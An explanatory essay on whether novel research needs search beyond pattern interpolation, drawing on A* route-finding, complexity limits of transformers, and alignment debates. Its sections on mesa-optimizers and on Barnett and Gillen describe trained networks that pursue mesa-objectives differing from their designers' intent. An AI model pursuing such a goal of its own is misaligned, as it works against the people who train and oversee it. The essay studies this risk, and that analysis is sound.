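# Whether transformative tasks such as novel scientific research require search beyond pattern interpolation

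## What the question asks

A transformative task is one whose automation would greatly speed up science, technology or the economy. Four kinds are relevant here. AI research involves thinking of a change to a training method, running it and working out why it failed. Other scientific research requires hypotheses, experiments and proofs that nobody has yet written down. Engineering design requires an object, such as a chip or an aircraft wing, that meets many requirements at once. Open-ended planning involves projects that run for months or years and whose plans must change as new information arrives.

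The systems that might take over this work are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a very large set of examples. A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produces each token with one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers.

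The dispute is over whether a trained neural network can do transformative tasks by extending and recombining the patterns it has learned, or whether these tasks require search, which means working out a new solution on the spot. The answer matters for forecasts of AI capability and for the safety worry that training might produce a network that pursues a goal of its own.

### One journey, three methods

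Computer science courses often teach route-finding on a simplified map of Romania with twenty towns. A traveller in Arad wants the shortest route to Bucharest.

The traveller could look up the route in a stored table that lists the best route between every pair of towns. Somebody could work out the table for twenty towns in an afternoon, but real road networks are much larger. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) reports that a full table for Western Europe, a network of 18 million junctions, would take about 145 hours to compute and more than a petabyte of memory to hold. Each lookup would then take 0.06 microseconds.

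A rule of thumb takes far less computation than a search. One such rule is to always drive to the neighbouring town closest to Bucharest in a straight line. From Arad, it leads to Sibiu, then Fagaras, then Bucharest. UC Irvine's *Heuristic Search* slides put that route at 450 km, while the best one, through Rimnicu Vilcea and Pitesti, is 418 km. A rule like this is a heuristic, which maps a kind of situation directly to a response without comparing alternatives. This one ranks the next towns but doesn't compare routes. A neural network can learn heuristics in training without anyone writing them down.

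The third method is a search algorithm. A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, gives every town it reaches a score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance driven so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left, here the straight line to Bucharest. The algorithm always continues from the town with the lowest score. On the Romanian map it runs like this:

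| Step | Continue from | New scores, in km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arad | Sibiu 140 + 253 = 393; Timisoara 118 + 329 = 447; Zerind 75 + 374 = 449 |
| 2 | Sibiu | Rimnicu Vilcea 220 + 193 = 413; Fagaras 239 + 176 = 415; Oradea 291 + 380 = 671 |
| 3 | Rimnicu Vilcea | Pitesti 317 + 100 = 417; Craiova 366 + 160 = 526 |
| 4 | Fagaras | Bucharest 450 + 0 = 450 |
| 5 | Pitesti | Bucharest 418 + 0 = 418 |

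At step 4 the algorithm already has the complete route that the rule of thumb found. It continues because Pitesti has a score of 417 and might still lead to a shorter route, which it does. No road is shorter than a straight line, so no route through a remaining town can be shorter than that town's score. The algorithm can stop after step 5 because all the remaining scores exceed 418.

The three methods behave differently when something changes. If the road from Fagaras to Bucharest closes, the traveller using the rule of thumb drives to Fagaras, finds the road closed, returns to Sibiu, and then follows the same rule back to Fagaras, repeating the loop forever. The table's entry for Arad happens to remain correct, but its entry for Fagaras is wrong until somebody recomputes it. A* needs only the corrected map to find a route that works, but it can also fail if its information about the world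 is wrong.

Flexibility requires more computation at the time of use. Bast and colleagues report that on the Western European network, Dijkstra's algorithm (in effect A* without the estimate) examines about 9.3 million junctions and takes 2.2 seconds per query. One method between this and the petabyte table spends five minutes preparing shortcuts, needs no more memory than Dijkstra's algorithm, and then answers each query in 110 microseconds after examining 280 junctions. Doing work in advance like this is called amortization. In a neural network, amortization means doing the work of search during training, so that the trained network gives the answer directly.

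Search can also use heuristics. A*, for example, uses a straight-line estimate, which is a rule of thumb. In *Traffic-Aware Navigation in Road Networks* (2026), ordinary A* found routes as good as those from Dijkstra's algorithm while examining fewer junctions. Inflating the estimate made A* rely on it more, so it examined even fewer junctions but returned the worst routes.

### Interpolation

The usual word for what a network does with learned patterns is interpolation. In its strict geometric sense the word is no help here.

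A training example described by n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. The convex hull of the examples is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In the strict sense, a system interpolates when a new case falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new cases almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They build on Bárány and Füredi's theorem that, for $N$ random points in a $d$-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point lands in their hull goes to 1 as $d$ grows if $N > 2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and a small black-and-white image of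 a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition: in high dimensions nearly all of a shape's volume is close to its boundary, so a new point tends to fall outside the hull of the earlier ones.

The same is true of real data. Balestriero and his co-authors studied a standard image-recognition network that represents each picture internally as a list of 512 numbers. When they used ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With twenty numbers, 26% did, and with thirty, about 1%. Yet networks of this kind recognize new pictures very well. By the strict definition, then, every modern system is always extrapolating, whether it succeeds or fails, so the definition cannot separate routine work from new science.

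Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion but also gives reason to doubt that the hull is a useful measure. He compressed the last hidden layer of several small image classifiers from 128 numbers to eight or even four without hurting their accuracy, and most test images fell inside the hull in that compressed space. In a 16-number version, only about half did, and distance to the nearest training example predicted a correct answer better than whether the image was inside the hull. These were small networks classifying digits and thumbnail photographs, so the result is only suggestive for language models, but it fits the intuition that errors are more likely far from familiar cases.

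Interpolation is therefore best understood loosely, as producing an answer by blending, extending or recombining patterns learned in training. A case is out of distribution when it differs from the training cases in a way that matters to the task. For example, a digit in green ink may be out of distribution for a classifier that relies on colour, but not for one that relies on shape.

This looseness makes the question hard to answer. There is no agreed way to measure how far a new theorem is from the textbooks, and if "recombining" can describe any output, the claim that AI merely interpolates can never be wrong and is of little use. "Interpolates" is still a meaningful word because it describes how an answer was produced. A table and A* can both give the 418 km route, so a correct answer, however impressive, does not by itself show which process produced it.

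### Two meanings of "search"

"Search" is harder to define, because people in the debate use it for different things. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022), uses it broadly. A general-purpose search process takes a problem or goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that solves it. The definition doesn't specify how. In Wentworth's example, someone planning a grocery trip notices that time is tight and shops are plentiful, so they first pick a free slot in their calendar and then a shop near where they will be at that time. The shopper never lists complete plans and scores them. Wentworth adds that even the route-finding algorithm A* solves subproblems, such as finding the best way to an intermediate town, rather than listing complete routes.

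Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, uses "search" more narrowly, to mean "a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one". A process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. He gives A* as a central example and a thermostat as a central counterexample.

Vendrov and Wentworth discussed this in the comments under Vendrov's essay, and much of their disagreement was about the meaning of "search". Both thought that people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and consider few finished candidates, perhaps a few dozen by Vendrov's guess. Vendrov considered this "not very search-like", while Wentworth thought it was what advanced search looks like. Vendrov also thought it strange to apply the word to Gauss–Jordan elimination, a fixed recipe that solves a set of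 linear equations without trying out candidate answers, and complained that Wentworth's description would include it. Another commenter worried that the description would also include lookup tables, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

Two people can agree on every fact about how a scientist works and still give opposite answers to "does science need search?" The two sides also disagreed substantively about whether training tends to produce search inside a network.

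A definition that covers both usages avoids the verbal part of the dispute. Search is a process that takes a goal and works out a solution at the time of use, by weighing candidates or breaking the problem into subproblems. This includes A* and the grocery shopper but excludes stored tables and bare rules of thumb. Gauss–Jordan elimination is a borderline case, but that matters little here. General-purpose search accepts goals from a wide range of problems. A satellite navigator's search is not general-purpose, because it can find a route between any two towns but cannot plan a dinner.

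### Where the search can sit

An AI system that has a language model in it offers several places for the work of search.

| Place | What happens there | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| In training | The learning algorithm looks through possible weights for ones that perform well; the finished network may then answer directly | The training run, but no search at the time of use |
| Inside the network | The network's own computation weighs options or splits up the problem before an output appears | Nothing in the output; researchers have to examine the internals |
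| In written reasoning | The model writes out attempts, checks them, drops some and then answers | The text, which may not be a full record of the computation |
| In an outside program | Software calls the model many times and keeps the proposals that pass a test | The program's code and its logs |

Inner search is work done inside the network. Outer search includes written reasoning, outside programs and repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same thing many times and keeping the best reply. Outer search works best with a verifier, which is a test, proof checker, simulator or grader that shows whether a candidate solution works. The task families differ considerably in how easily solutions can be verified. A proof checker can check a formal proof in moments, but the only way to verify a five-year plan may be to carry it out for five years. Task length is a separate difficulty.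 Researchers measure how well a model handles it by the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

One system can search in several of these places at once. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the leading Go and chess programs of the time as running a hand-written tree search guided by heuristics that a network had learned.

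### Mesa-optimizers

The safety worry comes from the same paper. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on its inner workings, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but its designer did the optimizing, and the cap itself runs no search.

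Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for weights that score well on an objective the programmers chose. Hubinger and his co-authors call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs an optimization process, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and what it optimizes for is its mesa-objective. Programmers do not write the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, so it may differ from the objective they had in mind. They give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things. Its training record would be the same either way, but only an agent that seeks doors would go to a blue one.

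A satellite navigation system that runs A* is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote its search algorithm and the driver supplies the goal. A network that only stores a separate answer for every input cannot be a mesa-optimizer either. Networks between these two cases are hard to classify because, as Hubinger and colleagues concede, there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer".

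### Four claims

"Transformative tasks require search" can mean at least four things, and people often argue for one and then conclude another.

1. The task needs search somewhere.
2. The search must happen inside the network.
3. The search must be general-purpose.
4. The search must serve a goal of the system's own.

The claim that transformative tasks require search somewhere is almost trivially true if training counts, since training is a search over weights and every network is produced by it. The claim has content if it means search at the time of use, on the particular problem. Even then, it doesn't follow that the network itself must do the searching, because written reasoning or an outside program might do all of it while the network only supplies good guesses.

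Inner search doesn't have to be general-purpose either. A network could learn to look ahead in one kind of puzzle but not in any other task. The third claim can also be true when the second is false, if an outside program does the planning and accepts many kinds of goals.

Mesa-optimization depends on the fourth claim, which is the furthest from anything the task itself requires. Wentworth stresses that a general-purpose search process is retargetable, meaning that it can plan for a different goal if given one. A planner that works toward whatever goal its user gives it would satisfy the first three claims without having a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, but they note in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

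## Arguments that novel work requires search, and the replies

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argue from the nature of scientific work to the kind of system that could do it. They wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, but speak only for themselves. They have very large projects in mind, such as the Manhattan Project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or a cure for cancer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

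1. A large research project allows an enormous number of sequences of actions, and very few of them succeed.
2. Nobody knows a successful sequence beforehand, so people can specify the project only by the outcome they want.
3. The project meets obstacles that are new and unlike one another.
4. Working out a response to every possible obstacle in advance would take too much computation.
5. A system that succeeds must therefore work out its strategies as the obstacles appear.

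Barnett and Gillen call such a system approximately consequentialist, meaning its behaviour is well described as taking actions to bring about an outcome. They don't describe its internal workings, which they expect to be messy, as in humans. If the argument is sound, research needs search when the system is used, though not necessarily inside the network. Barnett and Gillen also make a separate claim that training would specify such a system's goals badly.

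### Work that people can specify only by its outcome

Barnett and Gillen think new science is like being told to "bake a cake" without a recipe, because nobody can list the steps to a discovery before making it. For example, a doctor can say what a cure for cancer would do (remove all the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed) without knowing how to produce one.

They make this more precise with a condition on probabilities. Let $A$ stand for the early actions, $S$ for the later state of the world and $G$ for success. A goal is purely about the outcome if

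$$P(G \mid S, A) = P(G \mid S).$$

Success at some tasks depends only on the outcome. Someone who knows that a patient is cured doesn't need to know which experiments led to the cure to judge whether the work succeeded. An instruction to act kindly is different because it concerns the actions themselves. Many tasks combine both kinds of requirement, such as chess, which has rules about legal moves as well as the aim of checkmate.

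In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report on how advanced AI might develop, Eric Drexler argues that a project with one outcome doesn't need a single system pursuing it. In his model, comprehensive AI services, research consists of many bounded tasks, which separate AI services do with limited time and resources. In drug research, one service might propose molecules, another predict which are toxic, and another design the trial. Drexler argues that even the development of new AI services could be automated in the same way.

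Large organizations already divide research this way, so Drexler's model is plausible. But dividing the work doesn't remove the search. A set of services that proposes a thousand molecules, tests them and keeps the best is searching, even if each service only applies learned patterns. The model is a better reply to the claim that the search must serve the system's own goals.

Somebody also has to decide which tasks to give the services, and in new research those decisions depend on the latest results. If people make them, they limit how fast the research can go. Barnett and Gillen are interested in AI that speeds up research thirtyfold, and they note that such AI would do about 97% of the work. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the speedup could never exceed tenfold, however fast the services were. A service could direct the research instead, but it would have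 to plan for a wide range of problems, which is close to general-purpose search.

### Working out every response in advance

During the Manhattan Project, scientists invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate integrals that are too hard to calculate exactly. Barnett and Gillen give this as an example of a skill that nobody could have learned before the project began, because it didn't exist. They infer that a system doing such work can't rely on stored strategies.

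Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a similar point in a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. He said that even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, because the world is complicated. A rulebook of the form "if you observe this, do that" would need an unmanageable number of rules to match a mind that observes the situation and searches for an action that works.

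Suppose 40 independent yes/no features describe an obstacle, such as whether a chemical is available, whether the sample is contaminated, and whether the budget allows another run. A table with a rule for every possible obstacle would then need $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, rules. Working out every response would take about 35,000 years at one second of computing each, and storing them at 2,000 characters each would take 2.2 petabytes. Each additional feature doubles both the time and the storage. If a project runs into 10,000 of these obstacles, working out each response as it is needed would take under three hours in total.

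Precomputation looks hopeless here, but the calculation assumes that every combination of features needs its own response. Suppose instead that each feature has its own remedy. If the chemical is missing, order more. If the sample is contaminated, prepare another. Then 40 rules cover all 1.1 trillion combinations, including the vast majority that the system has never seen. There are also cases in between, where features interact only within groups:

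| How the right response depends on the features | What the system must store |
|---|---|
| Each feature has its own remedy | 40 rules |
| Features interact within eight groups of five | 8 × 2⁵ = 256 entries |
| Features interact within four groups of ten | 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 entries |
| Features interact within two groups of twenty | 2 × 2²⁰ ≈ 2.1 million entries |
| All 40 features interact | 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion entries |

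A large network has room for any of these except the last. The argument from precomputation therefore depends on how far research problems can be broken into parts, and we can't learn that by counting the possible cases.

Even a problem that does not decompose may not need search. For example, whether the number of "yes" features among the 40 is odd or even depends on every feature, but counting gives the answer.

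Search needs some structure too. Suppose a lock has 40 switches, opens at only one setting, and gives no hint until then. Trying settings one by one would take about 550 billion attempts on average. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, the simple rule "flip any switch that hasn't clicked" will open the lock in at most 40 flips. In the comments on his essay, Wentworth argues more generally that guessing becomes extremely inefficient as problems gain dimensions, so most of the work of search is reducing a big problem to small ones.

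So the same structure often helps both search and learned rules. Search has the advantage when a problem divides into manageable parts but nobody has learned how to divide it, so the system has to find the division while solving the problem. How often research is like that is an empirical question, and it needs evidence beyond the argument from hard tasks.

Barnett and Gillen also give a version of the argument that doesn't depend on counting. They argue that stored strategies are likely to fail against an entirely new class of obstacle, while a system that keeps track of its target outcome can try to work out a new strategy. This version is more convincing, but their reason for expecting such a system to succeed applies to obstacles similar to those it has already overcome. They say that an AI that can overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another in "roughly the same reference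 class", but a system that interpolates well could do that too.

### Learning and culture in place of search

People usually solve hard problems by reading what others have tried, copying what works and asking for help. In the comments under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov suggests that humans outdo other species mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge across continents and generations, so individuals needn't be especially good at search.

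Another commenter replied that a bundle of heuristics can't build a printing press or a steam engine unless it has acquired the right heuristics through long trial and error. Yet humans built steam engines without first being selected over generations for skill at building them.

The two positions are compatible. Most people don't have to search because somebody else already has, by experiment or by accident, and the result has been passed on through culture. A language model trained on human writing learns many of these results, which may be enough for any problem that resembles a solved one. For a problem that nobody has solved, some person or system still has to try things.

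Continued learning could replace much of that trying. A system that updates itself after each success or failure may come to respond well without comparing plans, but it needs either examples of good actions or quick feedback. A chess program gets plenty of feedback because it can play millions of games against itself. A research group whose experiment takes a year gets very little, so it has to think harder about which experiment to run.

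### Recombination in human science

The problems scientists solve may be less new than they look. If human science mostly recombines existing ideas, a system that recombines ideas well might be able to do science.

Brian Uzzi and colleagues found some support for the premise in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). They recorded which pairs of journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers and compared each pair's frequency with the frequency expected by chance. Most papers drew mainly on conventional pairs. The papers most likely to become highly cited combined a very conventional core with a few unusual pairs. About 9% of these papers reached the most-cited 5%, nearly twice the overall rate.

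The study is large, but it measures journals rather than ideas, and citations are an imperfect sign of importance. It also can't show how the researchers found their combinations. With 1,000 known ideas, there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples, almost all of them presumably useless. Saying that a discovery "merely" combined three known ideas therefore doesn't explain how anyone picked those three.

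The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat this picking as search. They see the central difficulty of frontier science as searching vast spaces of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests. AI helps by predicting which possibilities are worth pursuing. So although they describe science as combinatorial, they count recombination as a kind of search rather than an alternative to it.

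They do give interpolation an important role. They write that the scientific tasks that suit AI typically draw on the "interpolative power" of models trained on large amounts of data. They leave tasks with little data to human judgment, which includes guessing at causes and making analogies. In their model, a team's productivity is the product of four factors, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. If any factor is close to zero, productivity is too, so better designs do little for a team with no good questions.

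However, this division of labour is an assumption. Agrawal and colleagues suppose that judgment will remain hard for AI for about ten years, and they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. Their chapter shows how interpolation and search can work together, but it isn't evidence that AI can't do the tasks they reserve for people.

One of the historical examples in Barnett and Gillen could be explained by either search or pattern recognition. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley inserted electrodes into the unusually large nerve fibres of squid and worked out how nerve cells transmit signals. The size of the fibres was already known, and it made a new experiment possible. The discovery combined known things, but we can't tell from that whether the idea came from comparing many possible experiments or from recognizing at once that a big fibre would solve the problem. An expert with enough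 experience might recognize most good combinations this way, and that possibility is a more serious challenge to the case for search than the observation that science recombines known things.

### Whether training would produce search inside a network

Even if research needs search somewhere, a network won't learn to search internally unless training favours it. Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential reason to think training does. Training tends to find simple solutions, and a procedure that searches for good actions can be much more compact than a long list of situations and responses.

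Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's essay, added that the world favours general-purpose search. Creatures keep meeting new circumstances, for which they cannot have memorized responses. If failure is fatal, those that can solve unfamiliar problems survive. Ruthenis saw a parallel in machine learning, where developers often avoid repeating training examples. But a new example can still be similar to earlier ones. An unfamiliar problem puts pressure on the weights only if it comes up during training and the network's existing heuristics fail on it.

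Wentworth argues that there are general methods for generating heuristics. That would make search more attractive than if each new kind of problem required its own set. One such method is to ignore some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the original. The straight-line estimate in A* comes from this method, since it is the length of the shortest route for a traveller who can ignore the roads.

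Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. The straight-line estimate works between any two towns, and the grocery shopper's rule of finding a free slot first works for a dentist's appointment too. Finally, search is recursive, because the procedure that finds a whole route can also find the routes to towns along the way. Wentworth thinks this favours a procedure that accepts many goals over one with a fixed goal built in.

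Vendrov objects in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that a short program can take a very long time to run. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is valuable, but training doesn't face that trade-off. It optimizes the weights to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation per forward pass, so it selects for search only if search uses that computation better than a direct response would. Operations used to compare candidates are unavailable for improving the direct response.

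His illustrative network has at most 50 serial steps of 100 million operations each, or 5 billion in total. If evaluating one candidate takes 50 million operations, the network can evaluate at most 100 candidates, with no operations left to generate them. A chess position with 30 possible moves and 30 replies to each leads to 900 positions. Under a budget like this, a large collection of heuristics may well do better than search.

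Vendrov allowed for exceptions from the start, such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit, so search might be relatively efficient. After reading Wentworth's essay, he accepted general ways of generating heuristics as a strong argument for inner search, and said the essay had moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained networks. He still rejected the argument from compactness, and he thought recursion would favour search only in networks that feed their results back through the same layers. Transformers, the standard design for language models, do not do this within a forward pass.

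Vendrov's concession matters because he had argued the opposite only days earlier, but it was a change of opinion about what training would probably find. Neither he nor Wentworth had examined a network. The objection about computation is strongest for a single forward pass, where complexity theory also shows limits on what a fixed number of serial steps can do. It is much weaker against written reasoning, because a language model reads each token it writes back in and applies the same weights again, so it can use thousands of forward passes on one problem.

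### Deep and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky and Ngo debated a broader version of this issue in 2021. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, worked mostly by combining a huge number of memorized shallow patterns. He doubted that adding layers to such a model would be enough to produce general intelligence. He thought hard problems required deeper problem-solving patterns, which amount to searching for actions whose consequences score well by some standard.

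His reason was that hard problems contain many subproblems, and a training process that has to solve all of them will probably find patterns that work for many before it finds a separate solution to each. He pointed out that humans can design cars even though they have a brain region for vision and none for designing cars. Abilities that evolved for making stone tools and outwitting rivals turned out to be good for engineering.

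Ngo doubted that the human case would apply to AI. Humans evolved under pressure to survive and compete, and each person has to relearn most of what their parents knew, because the genome can't pass it on. Both conditions favor a general ability to pursue goals. Developers can train a network directly on mathematics or science, which puts it under less pressure to acquire that ability. Ngo expected AI to become very good at understanding the world while it was still poor at pursuing goals over long periods.

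He also gave examples of processes that produce impressive results but don't seem to search much. The visual system recognizes objects without comparing plans. A poet may think only a few words ahead and still write a long, carefully shaped poem. Yudkowsky agreed about vision, but said that no animal is only a visual system. He thought a cat catches mice largely through learned responses, adjusted by earlier successes and failures. Humans do more explicit search, which he considered part of the reason humans have spaceships and cats don't.

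Yudkowsky and Ngo were closer on mathematics. Yudkowsky said that a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorizing a great many shallow patterns while an outer program directed the search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view didn't rule it out. Science seemed harder to him because it requires hypotheses about the real world and a search for experiments whose results will distinguish between them. Ngo answered that these demands come in degrees, since an AI analysing particle collider data needs far less contact with the world than a human moving around in it. Yudkowsky granted that analysing data the AI hadn't helped gather would be meaningfully easier, but he didn't think anyone could do enough with that ability alone.

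Yudkowsky's claim was weaker than "transformative tasks require search". He said several times that very little is strictly necessary across all possible designs, and that he was describing what training would probably find first. He also admitted that he had trouble explaining his reasons to people who didn't already share them. Without a definition of "deep" that they could apply to a particular network, outsiders can do little to check the claim.

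Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on a rough test, which is that a system that has learned only shallow patterns should fail on examples slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky said he would have liked to predict that a model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18 metres. But he already suspected from Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, that the two abilities were close together. Ngo proposed a failure that depends on time. A system trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason very well within that span but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing in its training had required a longer memory.

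## What complexity theory proves about answering in one pass

In an online discussion of when training produces mesa-optimizers, one participant claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another replied with a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players start with an empty string and take turns adding "A" or "B" to the end. After each turn, a program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a public formula that turns any text into 256 bits that look random but are always the same for the same text. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the string is 1.

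### Working through the hash game

With two choices on each of ten turns, the game has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible endings. A program can find perfect play by computing every string that could arise, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 hashes, and then working backwards. The second player moves last, so they can win from any position just before the last turn where at least one letter gives a first bit of 0. One turn earlier, the first player avoids those positions if possible. The program continues like this back to the empty string.

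A rule of thumb would need some feature of the current string that shows which letter is better. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to have no usable features of this kind. Changing one letter changes about half the output bits, and nobody knows how to predict the first bit better than a coin toss without computing the hash. People believe no shortcut exists because years of attempts to find one have failed, but no one has proved it.

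Memorization would work for this exact game, which has only 1,023 positions where a player has to choose. It would not work if the game started from a random 256-bit string, because there are about 10⁷⁷ such strings.

The participant who had defended heuristics accepted the example, but replied that the claim was about "realistic" tasks and admitted not knowing how to define them. The restriction is reasonable, because nobody designed nature to hide its patterns, and a chemist who changes one atom in a molecule often gets a substance with similar properties. Search doesn't get very far with the hash game either, because a game of fifty turns has about 1.1 quadrillion endings.

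### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The 1,024 lines of play in the hash game are independent, so 1,024 processors could follow them all at once. Within each line, every hash takes the previous one as its input, so ten hashes have to happen in sequence however many processors there are. A forward pass can do an enormous number of operations in parallel, but its layers limit how many it can do in sequence.

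Complexity theorists study this limit with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length n (as n² or n³, for example), and the circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

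*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer answering in one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming its internal numbers have about log n bits of precision for an input of length n. Each layer multiplies, adds and averages numbers, which a circuit with majority gates can do at a fixed depth. A fixed number of layers therefore also has a fixed depth, and a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far higher than is used in practice.

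Tracking shuffled cups is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Given five cups in a row and a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges the row in one of 120 ways, the task is to find where each cup ends up. The order of the shuffles matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. If the cups start as ABCDE, swapping the first two and then moving the last to the front gives EBACD. Doing the same two shuffles in the opposite order gives AEBCD.

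*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem in one pass for lists of every length, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on the task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Transformers that wrote down the order after each shuffle solved the task.

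Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the two were equal, Merrill and Sabharwal's result would no longer rule out solving systems of linear equations in one pass.

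*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without relying on a conjecture, that a language model with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length to apply L functions one after another. The task is exponentially easier with one more layer. But according to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), applying functions this way is more complicated than following a chain of facts such as "the teacher of the neighbour of Anna's boss", and an unconditional proof for such chains still seems to be missing.

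These bounds all concern inputs that grow while the number of layers stays fixed, so they may not matter at ordinary input sizes. Neighbouring shuffles can be combined in pairs, and then the results in pairs, so 1,024 shuffles take only ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) considers a related problem, deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. It shows that some transformer with d layers can solve this for every network with up to 2^((d−20)/2) points, which is about a million points for 60 layers. It does not show that training would find the necessary weights.

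### What written steps add

Each token a transformer writes leads to another forward pass, so the number of layers no longer limits how many sequential steps the computation can take. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes T steps can evaluate any circuit of T gates by computing one gate per step.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's expressive power depends on the number of chain-of-thought steps. The table combines its results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

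| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the five cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because there are only polynomially many texts of that length, so a circuit could check them all in parallel.

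The last row is a large gain, since P includes route-finding and solving linear equations. But most theorists believe that some search problems, such as finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, are outside P. Written reasoning removes the limit on depth but doesn't make every search feasible. A polynomial number of steps can also be large in practice. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² steps means a million forward passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider polynomially many passes through a large model likely to be intractable. Their construction also uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified network.

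If a research problem is too deep for one forward pass, that is a reason to expect steps outside the pass, not inner search.

### Serial problems and research

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that many important problems need more sequential computation, and that adding parallel computation won't be enough. It illustrates this with Sudoku. Many squares in an easy puzzle can be filled independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra solvers don't help much.

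Liu and his co-authors call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it at a depth that grows only as a power of log n. This definition is stricter than the one Li and colleagues use, and it excludes the five cups. If the standard conjectures hold, it includes predicting Rule 110, a row of cells that repeatedly switch on or off according to eight simple rules. Predicting a cell after N updates is as hard as any problem in P, so a general shortcut would give a shortcut for every problem in P. Liu and his co-authors argue similarly about predicting the motion of many colliding particles, because billiard balls can be arranged to carry out any computation.

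Liu and colleagues' case for mathematical questions is weaker. School word problems resemble circuits, because each quantity depends on earlier ones, and evaluating an arbitrary circuit is believed to be inherently serial. But the difficulty of word problems with six million steps does not make a six-step problem hard. They also cite measured gains from longer reasoning, which are a separate kind of evidence.

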